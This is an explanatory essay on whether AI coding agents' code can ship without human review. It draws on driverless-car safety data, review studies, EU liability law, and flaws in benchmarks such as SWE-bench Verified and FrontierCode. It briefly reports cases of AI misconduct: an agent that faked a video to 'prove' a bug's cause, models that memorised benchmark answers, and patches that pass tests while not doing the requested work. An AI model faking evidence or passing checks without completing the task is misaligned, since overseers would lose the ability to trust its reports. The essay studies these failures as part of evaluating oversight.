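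That could well be true, but his paper doesn't measure it. The paper reviews other people's research and lists a controlled comparison of human and AI reviewers among the studies still needed. Until that comparison is done, he writes, claims that either is better "rest on proxy evidence". He also keeps human approval for high-risk changes and new designs, so he doesn't rely on a single average either.

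### What driverless cars have shown

The best-known calculation in favour of imperfect machines is in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. They modelled road deaths in 500 possible futures, two of which are described in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and take 40 years to reach 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives over the long run in all 500 futures, and in most of them it also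 saved more in the near term.

Kalra doesn't conclude that "better than average" is good enough. A bad crash could cause a public backlash that stops the whole industry, so she puts the right threshold somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, when the study came out. RAND says neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced it.)

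Kalra and Groves's model also assumes that driverless cars get safer by driving, so early use speeds up the improvement. This is only partly true of coding agents. AI companies learn from how people use their agents, but one software company's decision to merge code without reading it adds almost nothing to what they learn. That company can keep its reviewer while it waits for next year's agents, and lose only some time and money.

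Waymo's cars have turned out to be much more than 10% safer. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, all on surface streets. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had in the same places (about 183 instead of about 1,024), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

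The comparison is careful. The human rate comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use, and give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They count Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault. They can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

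*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports much the same result from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers.

Ng is right about the cars, but Waymo itself doesn't follow the Waymo Rule. The company says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish what counts as safe enough. It decides that before each software release, through a separate process that includes a "safety case" (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk).

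### Formulas, experts and the effect of one bad mistake

Psychologists were comparing human judgment with simple formulas long before driverless cars. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which experts and statistical rules predicted the same things about people, such as a diagnosis or how well a student would do. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%.

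This supports the idea that a method can deserve trust because of its record, even if an expert finds its reasoning crude. It supports AI coding less directly, because the formulas always gave the same answer for the same data and the researchers eventually learned whether each prediction was right. A coding agent's output varies from run to run, and a mistaken test pass may go unnoticed for years.

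People often reject the better method anyway. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would perform, and let them choose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had watched the model work and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

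In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain describes the same reaction among programmers, who catch an AI "doing something dumb once" and decide they must check it forever. Jain, whose company sells tools to teams that use agents, thinks there is now too much code for people to keep checking. But a shortage of reviewers doesn't make the agents more reliable, and Jain would still send changes to login code or database structures to a human reviewer.

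The people in Dietvorst's experiments were making a mistake only because the model was better, and some of them had seen the scores. A programmer who distrusts an agent usually has no such scores. One strange error can also be informative if it reveals a kind of failure that the usual checks don't cover. According to Business Today (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suspected in May 2025 that models make things up less often than people but "in more surprising ways", though he was talking about factual claims rather than code.

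Not everybody reacts with aversion. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recalls asking an agent to prove which change had caused a bug. It made a convincing video of the bug appearing after that change. When he tried it by hand, he found that the agent had faked the whole thing, but he then started using agents more.

### Which human, which tasks, which failures

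The meaning of "better than humans" depends on which humans are being compared. Waymo's baseline is everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo has also used a harder test, comparing its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a sober, attentive driver. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

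Programmers vary a lot too. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, says that when someone manages the AI well, its code is usually better than decent hand-written code but worse than the best. If he is right, the AI writes better code than the average programmer. It may still write worse code than the specialist a bank would have chosen to write its payment system, and that specialist is the relevant comparison for the job.

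His proviso also makes it hard to speak of the AI's average performance, because an agent's results depend on the person giving it instructions. A Waymo car, by contrast, drives the same way whoever is in the back seat. Ng's version of the test also relies on programmers' own judgment. If each programmer asks whether the AI did better than they would have, the weakest will find it easiest to say yes, even though they are the least able to judge whether it did.

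An average also depends on the mix of tasks. Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). Yet their reported advantage over human drivers was larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), because the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The advantage also varied by type of crash. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer when one vehicle ran into the back of another.

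The same thing can happen with code. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of routine changes and 20% of difficult ones, while a programmer fails on 5% and 10%. If nine changes in ten are routine, the agent's average failure rate is 3.8% and the programmer's is 5.5%. A team that looked only at those averages would give the agent every change, but giving the difficult ones to the programmer would lower the overall failure rate to 2.8%.

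Finally, anyone comparing averages has to decide whether to count failures or add up their costs. Suppose the unreviewed agent in the table had an extra 0.1% chance of exposing every customer's card details, at a cost of 500,000 euros. Its failure rate would rise only from 8% to 8.1%, but its expected cost per task would rise from 85 euros to 585, nearly three times the human programmer's.

### Counting miles and counting code changes

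A mile has an agreed definition, and American police forces record crashes in broadly similar ways, although the damage threshold for a report varies by state. Even so, the IIHS researchers had to clean the data extensively before they could compare anything. They removed hundreds of duplicate records and about a quarter of the reported crashes, including some that weren't real crashes. They judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

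Software has no standard unit for comparing error rates, as driving has the mile. A dispute over rsync, a popular tool for copying files between computers, shows why this matters. After users blamed AI for new bugs, someone compared the releases made with Claude's help with earlier ones and found "more code, same bugs", which they took as evidence that Claude hadn't made things worse. A commenter on Hacker News replied that this is a net negative unless the program needed the extra code.

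Both sides can cite the same numbers. If an old release changed 1,000 lines and had ten bugs, and a new one changed 5,000 lines and had ten bugs, the rate per line fell by 80% and the rate per release stayed the same. If 2,000 lines would have been enough, the maintainers also have 3,000 unnecessary lines to look after.

The releases may also have involved different kinds of work. Andrew Tridgell, who develops rsync, wrote in a post quoted by OSnews that a flood of AI-generated security reports had forced him to plan much more testing and protection against attacks. A comparison with years that had fewer such reports would partly measure that change.

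Companies that sell measurement tools also use different units, sometimes in the same report. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from one such company, Faros AI, for teams that moved from low to high use of AI. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level, while the defect rate per developer rose sixfold, from 9% to 54%. A rate per developer can rise just because each developer merges more. For the same reason, Angel (2026) points out in *superhuman AI coding still makes software worse*, the number of failures can grow even as the failure rate per change falls.

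Blame is also harder to assign in software. Supporters of driverless cars often say, as RAND's article does, that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* objects that the government report behind the usual 94% figure called the driver's error only the last event in a chain and warned against treating it as the cause. Waymo avoids the issue by counting crashes regardless of fault. A software team usually can't, because it has to trace a failure to a particular change before counting it against the AI or a person. If an agent's correct edit exposes a mistake that a person made six years ago, one team will blame the agent and another the person.

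The cleanest comparison would be to have a programmer and an agent do the same work independently, put both versions into use and see what breaks. Few companies will pay to build everything twice, but AI Productivity's article concedes that it is hard to know which version was better without shipping both.

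## The view that a person must understand and answer for the code

An agent could make fewer mistakes than people on average and still be risky to leave unsupervised. Its mistakes might occur where nobody thought to test. When one does harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible, and perhaps nobody who understands the code well enough to repair it. These three worries call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one. A team can respond to unpredictable mistakes with more tests, and it can hold an engineer responsible for code they never read. Of the three remedies, only making sure that somebody understands the code requires a person to read it.

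### Whether agents fail in unfamiliar ways

A learner driver usually gets a licence after a written exam and about an hour on the road. A driverless car could easily pass both, but few people would let it drive everywhere on that evidence. In *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, Gavran argues that this caution is justified. The examiner sees only an hour of driving but knows a great deal about people. Someone who can merge into traffic will almost certainly avoid an overturned truck, even though the exam didn't include one, but Gavran links to a video of a self-driving car that drove into one.

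Programmers use the same kind of knowledge when they choose tests. They know that people mix up `>` and `>=`, so they test the shop's shipping rule at exactly 50 euros. Gavran thinks an agent could make "much weirder and less predictable mistakes", which such tests would miss. He therefore wants far more tests from an agent or, better still, a formal model of the program that can generate them.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *f* be the share of changes that are faulty before testing, and *c* the share of those faulty changes that the tests catch. If the tests never reject a correct change, the share of passing changes that are faulty is

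$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)}$$

Suppose a programmer and an agent each get 10% of their changes wrong, and the tests catch 80% of the programmer's faulty changes but only 40% of the agent's. Among the changes that pass, 2.2% of the programmer's and 6.3% of the agent's are faulty. To match the programmer, the agent could get only 3.6% of its changes wrong before testing. These numbers are invented, and Gavran offers no real ones. His argument holds only if ordinary tests catch a smaller share of agents' faults than of programmers'.

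In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that language models and people make different kinds of coding mistakes. Human mistakes come from limits of memory, attention and reasoning, while a model's mistakes come from statistical patterns in its training data. He expects models to write code that makes sense within a few lines but clashes with the rest of the project, to copy insecure habits from public code, and to answer the same request differently each time. He concludes that teams can't rely on their assumptions about human code when they check AI code.

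But a tired programmer and a language model can produce the same bug for different reasons, such as writing `>` where they need `>=`. Chacón Sartori accepts that people also lose track of large projects. His paper contains no error counts for people or models.

Researchers who have counted mistakes in code mostly find that AI models make the same kinds as people, in different proportions. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) ran static analysis on 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and on versions of each function written by three AI models. In Python, the models often wrote functions that accepted an input and never used it. The analysis flagged this about 213,000 times in code from the model Qwen and 27,000 times in human code. The human code drew about 202,000 warnings for reaching into parts of an object that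 its author had marked as internal, which open-source programmers often do on purpose. In C, the five most common warnings for two of the three models were the same as for people.

The study is a limited guide to current agents. Its models were small or old, and one was GPT-3.5. Their prompts contained only a description of each function and its first line, which didn't always make clear what an input was for. A warning also doesn't mean that the program will fail. Still, an unused input is hardly a weird mistake, and any static analysis tool will find it.

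Other studies have similar findings, with some exceptions. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 pieces of AI code that failed to compile or crashed, and found that even the largest models often made simple mistakes and left out basic input checks. Earlier studies differ on how closely these mistakes resemble human ones. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study in which an AI model made some of the same common mistakes as people, and another that identified ten bug patterns unlike those in human code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) mentions a model that ignored the numbers in a user's request and made up its own, which few programmers would do.

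*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that on 125 programming-contest problems, OpenAI's o3-mini made 34 more errors than human contestants in the logic of its algorithms, but 25 fewer in turning algorithms into code. Tidy code was therefore a poor sign that the algorithm was right, which could mislead a reviewer. However, o3-mini is now an old model, and unlike agents, it couldn't run its programs before submitting them.

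The most direct test of whether AI errors are strange used puzzles rather than code. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of more than 1,700 people with those of two AI models, one run at three levels of reasoning effort. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People and models made similar errors, tending to choose a rule that was too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. When the models were more accurate than people, software trained to tell human errors from machine errors could not reliably beat chance.

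But people and models had trouble with different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean they found the same puzzles hard. If coding works the same way, a tester would recognise an agent's mistake on seeing it but might look for it in the wrong place. This supports a milder version of Gavran's argument. A team could correct for this mismatch by recording where its agents fail, although it would need to update the record whenever it switched models.

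### Who answers for code that nobody read

Willison treats an agent much like another team whose code he would use without reading, but he sees a flaw in the comparison. A team that hands over bad software damages its standing with colleagues, so it has a reason to be careful. "Claude Code does not have a professional reputation!" he writes, and it can't take responsibility for its work. He still uses its code without reading it because it keeps getting simple jobs right. He recognises this as the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong yet.

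Willison has also lost a way to judge how much care other people take. A project with a hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests used to be a sign that someone had put in a lot of work. An agent can now produce all of that in half an hour. He would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks.

Even if an agent has no career to protect, it can still have a track record, and the person who gives it work can have both. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, tracks the defects that each of its own engineers introduces. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, says in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review have their work sent to a human reviewer until their record improves.

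This gives engineers a reason to be careful without anyone reading every change, but the company has to trace defects back to people, and few companies seem to do so. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran a 2026 survey sponsored by CodeRabbit. The 377 respondents were engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, and 325 of them finished the survey. Only 22% said their organisation tracked defects that reached production.

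The survey also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change, 14% chose the person who approved it, and the remaining 38% chose neither.

Monperrus doesn't think a person has to answer for every approval. Automated tests and security scanners already block releases without anyone taking personal responsibility for each result. He would govern AI reviewers the same way and keep a named person responsible for high-risk changes and for code where the law requires one. He even expects regulators to accept "agent review certificates" as evidence that a company took proper care. He concedes that who is liable when an agent approves a harmful change still needs to be worked out.

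In its essay on StrongDM, Stanford Law School considers who would be to blame if the company's access-control software failed because of an error in code that no person had seen. The blame could fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. Chacón Sartori adds that someone may have supplied corrupted training data. He wants teams to keep their prompts, the model's outputs and the model version, so that investigators have a record to follow.

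A seller could truthfully tell a buyer that agents wrote the product, other agents tested it against imitation services, and its satisfaction score was above the threshold. The Stanford essay points out that there is no industry standard for what score is good enough, so the buyer can do little with this information.

Contracts don't help much either. According to the essay, the terms for AI-built products still offer the software "AS IS", in wording from when people wrote and reviewed software. Some companies explicitly put the risk on the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer. The Stanford essay describes a hypothetical warranty based on how many scenarios the seller has tested, but says that nobody has offered one and that insurers have no model for pricing the risk.

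European law gives some injured people a clearer route to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A corrigendum (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that anyone who sells an app, a plug-in or an AI tool commercially will be liable for the damage it causes, as kettle makers have long been. Sellers can also be liable for a bad update or a missing security update while they still control the software. Januschewsky has a personal interest in the rules, having built an app with Claude Code that other people are about to test. An injured user of such an app doesn't have to prove that the maker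 was careless, so it matters much less whether anyone reviewed the code.

But the directive doesn't cover many of the losses that faulty business software causes. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the rules concern damage to "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. ActuIA notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If an agent's bug costs the shop a week of sales, the owner will have to seek compensation elsewhere, probably under the contract.

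Each EU country must also write the directive into its own law. By 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. Lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

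### Why reviewing can take more understanding than writing

A company that accepts responsibility and pays compensation may still have nobody who can find the fault. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, thinks agents make this more likely. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand usually have to understand it first to make progress. When an agent makes the change and the automated checks pass, nothing forces the reviewer to understand the code, so they have to judge both the code and how well they understand it.

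People are often bad at judging their own understanding. Spinellis cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate it, and suggests that junior programmers are most at risk of accepting faulty AI code. He also cites a study in which students had to explain how devices such as sewing machines and can openers work. People tend to think they understand a mechanism much better than they do, and Spinellis expects the same with algorithms and software designs.

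He adds that AI code looks plausible even when it is wrong, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much. They accept bad suggestions, such as a duplicate of an existing function, and overlook things the system left out, such as a test.

None of the studies he describes measured people reviewing AI code, so his argument is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding. Reviewers could always approve human-written code without understanding it, but whoever wrote the code had usually understood it. When an agent writes the code, there may be no person who has.

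In *Why agentic AI needs better experts*, Spinellis gives an example of what an expert can add. He used OpenAI's Codex to change how a version of `sed`, a text-editing tool, handles its data. The change touched 13 files, adding 1,740 lines and deleting 609. The code compiled and ran at every stage, but 61 of his 78 instructions asked for improvements. In one case, the agent's code remeasured the whole output each time it added an item, so doubling the length of the output would make it take about four times as long to produce. He also caught duplicated code and a step that could have produced invalid text.

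This was one expert judging one session, and many of the improvements were small. Some of the tests he asked for were already missing before the agent changed the code. He accepts that a better agent, or better initial instructions, would have handled many of the requests. He also once broke the code himself and asked Codex to repair it.

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code without following every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI changes as thoroughly as human ones.

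CodeRabbit benefits if managers think human reviewers can't keep up, so its sponsorship is a reason for caution. The figures on intent and detail would also be more informative alongside the same figures for human-written code, since reviewers may not follow every detail of their colleagues' code either.

### How well human review works

Spinellis advises reviewers to be even more vigilant, which is hard when the amount of code keeps growing. In the LeadDev survey, half the respondents said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45%. Gill told Kerner that reviewers skim because they have other work to do and can't go through that much code line by line.

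Monperrus agrees with Spinellis that faulty AI code often looks right to a reviewer, but draws the opposite conclusion, that it would be better to have an independent agent check the code. He thinks people approve such changes because the code looks fine and the tests pass, so their review gives a company false confidence.

Research from before coding agents gives him some support. He cites the Microsoft research on deep errors in logic and a study in which most review comments concerned style, small improvements or questions about what the code was meant to do. Another study found a link between how much of its code a team reviewed and how many defects appeared after release, but this may be because careful teams both review more and write better code. Luu's account of Centaur also suggests that reading code finds few bugs for the time it takes.

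Monperrus gives no figure for the share of faulty changes that reviewers stop. He suggests measuring this for AI reviewers by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. A team could use the same test to measure what share of faults its human reviewers catch.

AI reviewers can also accept code after identifying a defect in it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of them, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have classed the behaviour in question as something the task didn't require. A team that looked only at the verdict would still have merged the faulty patches.

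People and agents also notice different things. In *PROBE* (2026), mistakes in arithmetic or comparisons, like the one in the shop's shipping rule, made up 18.5% of the bugs that coding agents reported but 9.9% of those that maintainers had fixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while people also asked for explanations and shared knowledge. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the human suggestions and 16.6% of the AI ones. The human suggestions may have been better, or programmers may find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. Human reviewers also needed 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI code than for human code.

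Even if people catch few bugs, reviewing code helps them learn how the program works. Monperrus thinks agents can replace much of this by explaining any file on request. He admits that teams would lose some informal conversation, and suggests pair programming and design discussions to make up for it. The Stanford essay, by contrast, warns that people who stop reading code will lose the ability to work out why it failed. HumanLayer experienced some of this problem when its unread code broke after four months and somebody had to debug it by hand.

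Gill would have teams choose which changes a person reads based on how the changes could fail and how much damage they could do, regardless of who wrote them. Changes to payments, access rights, database structures and shared interfaces would go to an engineer who knows that part of the system. This requires teams to recognize the dangerous changes, but 68% of the survey's respondents said their reviewers don't consistently know which ones need a closer look.

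## Does passing the tests show that the work is done?

A reviewer who can't tell which changes are risky will usually take passing tests as a good sign. Researchers started measuring how reliable that sign is in the 2010s, when they built programs that repaired bugs by trying small edits until the tests passed. They called a repair "plausible" if it passed the tests, and "correct" only if it made the program do what it should.

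### Plausible and correct patches

In 2015, Qi and colleagues reran the patches from some of these programs, as Wu, Feng and colleagues recount in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (2026). Some patches passed their tests but damaged the software's intended functions. Others had never really passed, because the test setup checked weak proxies for the program's output. Some of the bugs were in the PHP interpreter, which runs PHP code, and the test setup used the patched interpreter to help judge the results of the interpreter's own tests.

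Early automated repair programs produced patches that passed the tests, but most of those patches were wrong. A later team collected 1,988 test-passing patches from a tool called PraPR and labelled 83 of them correct, about 4%. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they had but failed new ones.

Coding agents do far better than PraPR. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software developers had checked by hand. The PatchDiff study ran all of the developer-written tests on 877 patches from three AI systems that had passed the benchmark, and found 68 of them (7.8%) faulty. The researchers also searched for inputs on which a patch and the original human fix behaved differently, and found such inputs for 260 patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged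 22 wrong and four right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had written down what the program should do in that case.

SWE-ABS, a study by a different team, used stronger tests for the benchmark and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before (19.8%). The new tests for 53 of the 500 problems first had to be repaired because they demanded details found only in the human fix. Similar faults may remain, so some of the rejected patches may be good. The true share of false passes on this benchmark probably isn't far outside 8% to 20%, but that range covers only faults in behavior.

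### What maintainers accept

Maintainers can reject a patch even when it behaves correctly. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass automated tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three Python projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI pull requests for 95 issues, and 265 of those pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

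Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without telling the maintainers who or what wrote each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. Even allowing for maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

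The adjustment assumes that a good AI patch is as likely to be unfairly rejected as a good human one. That may not be true, because a maintainer could recognize a patch from their own project's history and approve it without much scrutiny. The gap also varied widely between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so that figure could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's own strictness.

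The maintainers chose from three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs of its own.
- It fixed the issue but broke other code.
- It worked, but the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are false passes. The third is a fault only if somebody will have to read and change the code later, so StrongDM, whose people never read the code, could reasonably ignore many of those rejections. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often but had more patches rejected purely for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than the Claude models'.

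METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. It expects that better instructions would remove many of the objections. The maintainers couldn't run tests or style checks because CI no longer worked on such old versions of the projects. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The tasks were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average.

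The study's biggest limitation now is that it includes no model newer than late 2025, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to the agents of December 2026. There is weak evidence that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but most of that difference disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study from August 2025, gives some idea of how much work remains after code passes its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, including the property-based testing library Hypothesis, and passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none they could merge without changes.

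Four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one still had a fault in its main function. The staff guessed that each would take about 26 minutes to fix, while the original programmers needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. By that rough estimate, the agent saved about two thirds of the work, even though none of its patches was done.

### Tests that reject correct code

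Maintainers rejected many patches that SWE-bench Verified had passed, but the benchmark also failed patches that deserved to pass. OpenAI created it in 2024 to weed out unfair problems from the original SWE-bench. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a review of the 138 problems, out of 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

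The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that was too narrow. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program, to take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name will fail, because the test file crashes before it checks any diagrams.

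In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for more than the task description covered. For instance, a human programmer fixed three bugs in one function of the mathematics library SymPy with a single pull request. The benchmark's description mentioned only one of the bugs, but its tests covered all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but still failed the tests.

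OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't estimate the fault rate for the whole benchmark. But the audit found faults in 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had put the error rate at 5% to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

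This looks inconsistent with METR's review of 31 patches that had failed the tests, in which maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. But those patches weren't a random sample, and weak models fail mostly because their code is wrong. As models improve, the unfair problems make up more of what they still fail. The best score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, and 82 problems had known faults. The two groups didn't fully overlap, but models can't have had much room left to improve their scores honestly.

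Models could also pass an unfair test if they had memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the issue, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, a Python framework for building websites, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and got each to reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of some problems. It stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and asked other companies to do the same.

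### Grading whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark that avoids both errors, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers made tasks out of their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists "blockers", which a patch must satisfy before they would merge it, and lesser criteria such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Other patches get a weighted share of the points.

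Several of the checks address problems that SWE-bench Verified had. An AI model adapts the tests to the names and error messages in the agent's patch before running them, to avoid false rejections. This would have prevented the `get_annotation` problem. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, to avoid false passes. Other checks limit which files a patch may change, and a language model judges style. Each maintainer also tries two solutions on their own task, first a lazy one that should fail and then an unusual but correct one that should pass.

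Some blockers are strict. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but the maintainer still counted this as a blocker because the lines would go to different places if somebody later changed where warnings are sent.

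Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It adds criteria for thoroughness, meaning requirements that a competent programmer would infer without being told. For example, a customer might complain only about the shop's basket when the invoice page contains the same incorrect `> 50`. A thorough agent would fix both.

At release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, Grok 4.7 at 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon at 26.3%. A mergeable patch can lose points for style, so the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so these scores don't show that maintainers would refuse more than half of what these models write.

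Outsiders can't check much of this. Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that models won't train on them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that earlier version "Not enough info". The launch post also isn't entirely consistent about FrontierCode's accuracy. In one place it claims an 81% lower rate of false passes than a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and in another it claims 81% fewer errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks".

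Acceptance by a maintainer is a further check on the code, but like the tests, it can be wrong. The evidence is a side remark from Cognition, though it may be the most useful finding for teams that rely on human review. While checking the tasks, Cognition frequently found edge cases that the projects' own merged code had missed, and one audit found a security hole. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from what the maintainers originally merged.

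### A fix that passes while the requested operation does nothing

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) uses a real Django bug to show how a false pass happens. Programs usually collect the text they print and send it in batches. Calling `flush()` immediately sends any waiting text, so a user sees "Working..." while a long job runs. Django puts its own wrapper around the output, but calling `flush()` on that wrapper had no effect.

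Gao gave the bug to two small open models. One of them, Qwen3-Coder-30B, added a line to the wrong method. Simplified, its patch looks like this:

```python
class OutputWrapper(TextIOBase):
    def write(self, text):
        self._out.write(text)
        self._out.flush()        # the added line
```

The wrapper still has no `flush()` of its own. It inherits one from Python's `TextIOBase`, and that one doesn't pass the call on to the real output, `_out`. A correct fix leaves `write` alone and adds the missing method:

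```python
    def flush(self):
        if hasattr(self._out, "flush"):
            self._out.flush()
```

Django's official test replaces the real output's `flush` with a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything called it. The test then performs four steps. The table shows when a flush reaches the real output:

| Step in the test | Correct fix | Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write "Working..." | no | yes |
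| 2. Call `flush()` on the wrapper | yes | no |
| 3. Write "OK" | no | yes |
| 4. Check that the mock recorded a flush | passes | passes |

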